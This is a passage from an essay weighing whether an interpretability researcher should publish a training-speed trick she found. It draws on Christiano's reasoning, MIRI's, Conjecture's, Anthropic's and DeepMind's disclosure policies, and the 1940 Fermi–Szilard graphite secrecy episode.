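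Neither side has much evidence. Nobody has shown that H3 or Hyena changed a leading model, and by early 2025 interpretability had produced few practical safety tools. The commenter's tools could still be built, and they would probably need many contributors. The shift isn't such a tool, so this argument supports publishing the researcher's methods and code for studying heads more than publishing her training curve.

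Paul Christiano considered a closely related choice in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted ARC Evals to publish more about what language-model agents can do, even when it couldn't do so without also revealing small improvements in how to build them. As a wild guess, he put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from faster progress. He argued that people who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the information mostly helps outsiders such as policymakers. He also thought withholding was risky, because limiting public understanding could end in catastrophe.

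Much of Christiano's argument doesn't carry over to the shift. A faster training recipe is useful to the people who build models but not to policymakers. As in his essay on RLHF, he expected early progress to slow later progress. He guessed that a day gained now by improving agents would be offset by half a day lost later, but thought this mattered less for making language models more efficient. His method of comparing the two expected effects, instead of assuming that withholding is the cautious choice, does carry over.

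### Rules that organisations have adopted

MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI made the change because it was trying to develop clearer basic concepts for thinking about AI, and he didn't know whether success would also help people build more powerful systems.

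Soares thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they turned out like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable but no faster. The effect of publishing was much less clear if the ideas were more like probability theory, which can't classify a picture of a cat but which the people who developed machine learning relied on heavily. He thought it could take a long time to find out which they resembled, and favoured delays in publishing that might also be very long.

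The design of H3 drew on induction heads, which supports his worry. By this reasoning, the researcher's explanation of previous-token heads could have effects she can't foresee. The shift has an obvious use, so she would learn little more about its effects by delaying publication for a long time.

Safety was only part of MIRI's motive for withholding research. Soares also expected his colleagues to work faster if they spent less time writing for outsiders, and thought few people would benefit from half-finished ideas. He reported that MIRI researchers avoided entire lines of thought they hadn't yet checked for danger, and that they said they could think more freely in closed meetings where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Leo Gao worried about the same inhibition, but blamed it on people's fear of discussing capabilities. Both could be right, since a promise of privacy removes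 that fear for people in the meeting but may increase it for everyone else.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get feedback and persuade donors, and that people outside MIRI would lose useful ideas. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's own research. MIRI has since turned towards policy and public outreach, a change that readers welcomed in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI wrote the 2018 rule for a research programme that no longer dominates its work, so the rule is better evidence of what MIRI thought then than of what it does now.

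Conjecture's policy most closely matches the researcher's problem. Its first three examples of dangerous information are code that trains networks faster, a technique for doing so and a theory that leads to such a technique. Conjecture would even conceal that it was using, or was interested in, a published method of this kind, because its interest might draw attention to the method. Leake expressed the same concern in her remark that the ship has 85 per cent sailed.

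Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it. A private one is open to named groups, which can include other organisations. Anything that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Staff, including senior managers, lose their jobs if they deliberately leak a secret.

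Conjecture also describes what to do when an employee on a public project thinks of an experiment that might improve capabilities. The employee should talk privately to the project leader or to the person responsible for such cases, then the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They can then start a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the idea is, and release it if it proves safe. If the chance of a capability gain is very small and the idea helps alignment, the employee can discuss it normally.

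At Conjecture, the hypothetical researcher could have done her 25 test runs under a secrecy rule made for the purpose, with colleagues to check her tuning. Nobody outside could benefit from the work, but the separate project would only partly address Chan's concern about testing, because the researcher would still spend those weeks on capabilities work.

Readers of the policy worried mostly about delay. One warned that outsiders take months to do what a company expects to take days. This reader proposed that anyone who wants to share a private project should get an answer within a day, and anyone who wants to change a project's status should get one within five working days. The same reader thought it unwise for only one person to know all the secrets, because that person would have nobody to discuss the company's strategy with. Another noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more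 people learn it, because each of them has to agree.

Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt policies like its own. It later reported that many had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to one. Conjecture's policy was still on its website in August 2026, though that doesn't prove that staff follow it. The company has also moved away from much of the interpretability research it was doing in 2022.

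Anthropic has disclosed far less. *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* quotes a March 2023 LessWrong comment in which Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, described its procedure. Anthropic treated no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases to a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considered safe. This is consistent with the policy, because a list of withheld topics would show competitors where to look, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how strict the reviews are or how often they stop publication. His comment is also more than three years old, and Anthropic's business has grown greatly since.

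A company that trains frontier models can withhold a training improvement from everyone else and still use it. If the invented researcher worked at Anthropic and her reviewers kept the shift secret, one of the companies most able to exploit it would still have it. Secrecy would slow down Anthropic's competitors but not necessarily Anthropic. The company would have both safety and commercial reasons for that decision, and an outsider couldn't tell which had mattered. In the 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that the interpretability team felt considerable pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company, while another thought the team chose its research almost independently.

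In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. The reported motive was to stop competitors from benefiting. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the original transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

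Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's own models in a poor light and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A policy based on safety would give such papers priority because they show where AI systems fail. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the same report, gives DeepMind's response that researchers learn early from the process which work they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

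Other companies have become more secretive too. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, and says this slows the exchange of ideas. Companies may therefore already be doing, for commercial reasons, some of what Leake asked alignment researchers to do, although the effect is uneven because each company keeps using its own discoveries. Secrecy may also hurt the companies themselves. Fortune reports that DeepMind began losing more staff to competitors around the time it tightened its rules, and that the analysts who compiled the figures think the rules may have made it less attractive to researchers.

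### The graphite measurement of 1940

The commenter who compared interpretability researchers with nuclear physicists was referring to early research on graphite for nuclear reactors. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. Graphite was an obvious candidate because it is cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew precisely how many neutrons it absorbed.

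In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons at Columbia University in New York, and found the absorption low enough for graphite to look promising for a reactor. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared a German atomic bomb, wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed. Szilard had tried something similar in 1939 but failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results on the neutrons that fission releases.

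Walther Bothe made the corresponding measurement in Heidelberg and reported in early 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Impurities in his samples probably caused this result, since even a trace of boron absorbs many neutrons. The German project used heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Germany never completed a working reactor. In the popular version of the story, Fermi's silence was decisive, because Bothe would have looked for his mistake if he had seen the American figure.

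Historians give secrecy less credit. Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, found that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle had pointed out the effect of boron and other impurities, but army officials decided that producing sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when heavy water seemed to be available. They might have paid for it if they had seen the American number, so withholding it may well have helped. But nobody can show that it changed the outcome, and the German project had many other difficulties.

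Everyone in the field had the idea of using graphite, so the valuable part of Fermi's secret was the measurement showing that it worked. A test of a training improvement can be valuable for the same reason. The hypothetical researcher's careful test of the shift would be most useful to an engineer who had tried the idea on a badly tuned model and dropped it.

The circumstances were very different, though. Only a handful of groups could make the measurement, which required large amounts of unusually pure graphite. The war had already cut off most exchange between the two sides, and Szilard knew whom he wanted to keep the number from. The researcher is worried about many companies, including some that employ her friends, and any of them could repeat her measurement in a day. Szilard's failure in 1939 may be the better comparison, since one group's refusal to keep quiet was enough to defeat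 him.

### Where the shift belongs

The best option for the researcher depends on how large the gain is, whether other people already have it, and how much her paper depends on it. The next table describes two situations. The first is close to the example so far, and the second changes the details to favour secrecy in every respect.

| | Small and familiar | Large and apparently new |
|---|---|---|
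| Compute gain after careful testing | 1.02 or less | 1.4, on models of several sizes |
| Similar changes in public | The speedrun's smear module | None that she or her colleagues can find |
| Her paper without the shift | Loses its best experiment | Reaches the same conclusion by disabling heads |
| Likely time until someone else finds it | Months | Several years |
| Expected speedup of AI development from publishing | Hours at most | One or two weeks |

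In the first situation, she should publish in full. Keeping the shift secret would deprive her readers of the strongest evidence about previous-token heads, and anyone who wanted the recipe could copy it from the speedrun. She can report the training curves, including the slower steps that cancelled most of the gain, which might save other people from trying it. A delay would only hold up her colleagues. She has no reason to promote the shift as a training trick, so she can leave it out of the title and focus her announcement on the heads.

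Leake would still object to even a few hours in the wrong direction, but by her own test, publishing is better if the paper saves alignment researchers more time than that.

In the second situation, she should publish the finding about the heads without the shift. Her readers lose little, because the other experiments support the same conclusion, and the paper gives them no particular reason to look for a faster way to train. She must not hint at an unpublished result. Any engineer who read a sentence about "promising efficiency gains, to be described elsewhere" would know that there was something to find.

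She should also tell a few people. Without a second opinion, she could easily be wrong about a gain as large as 1.4, and one person searching for earlier versions of the idea is likely to miss some. If she tells her four closest colleagues and three experienced researchers elsewhere, and each is 95 per cent reliable, the chance that none of them leaks the shift is about 70 per cent. The roughly 30 per cent chance of a leak is a considerable risk, but a leak after two years would still have delayed the shift by two years.

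She would then need a rule for ending the secrecy. Every few months, she or a colleague could check the speedrun records and new papers for anything similar. Once someone else had published the idea, she would gain nothing by staying silent and could release her own experiments. She should expect when she decides to withhold the idea that she might get no credit for it, which is a real sacrifice for a researcher early in her career.

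The choice is harder if the gain is 1.4 but her paper depends on the shift. She could circulate the full version privately and publish only its conclusions, but other readers couldn't check them. She should first look for a different experiment that shows the same thing. For example, she could give the previous token's information to the keys of a single head, as Olsson and colleagues did for every head, and see whether that head stops depending on the layer below. If the experiment worked and didn't speed up training, she could publish it without revealing the shift.
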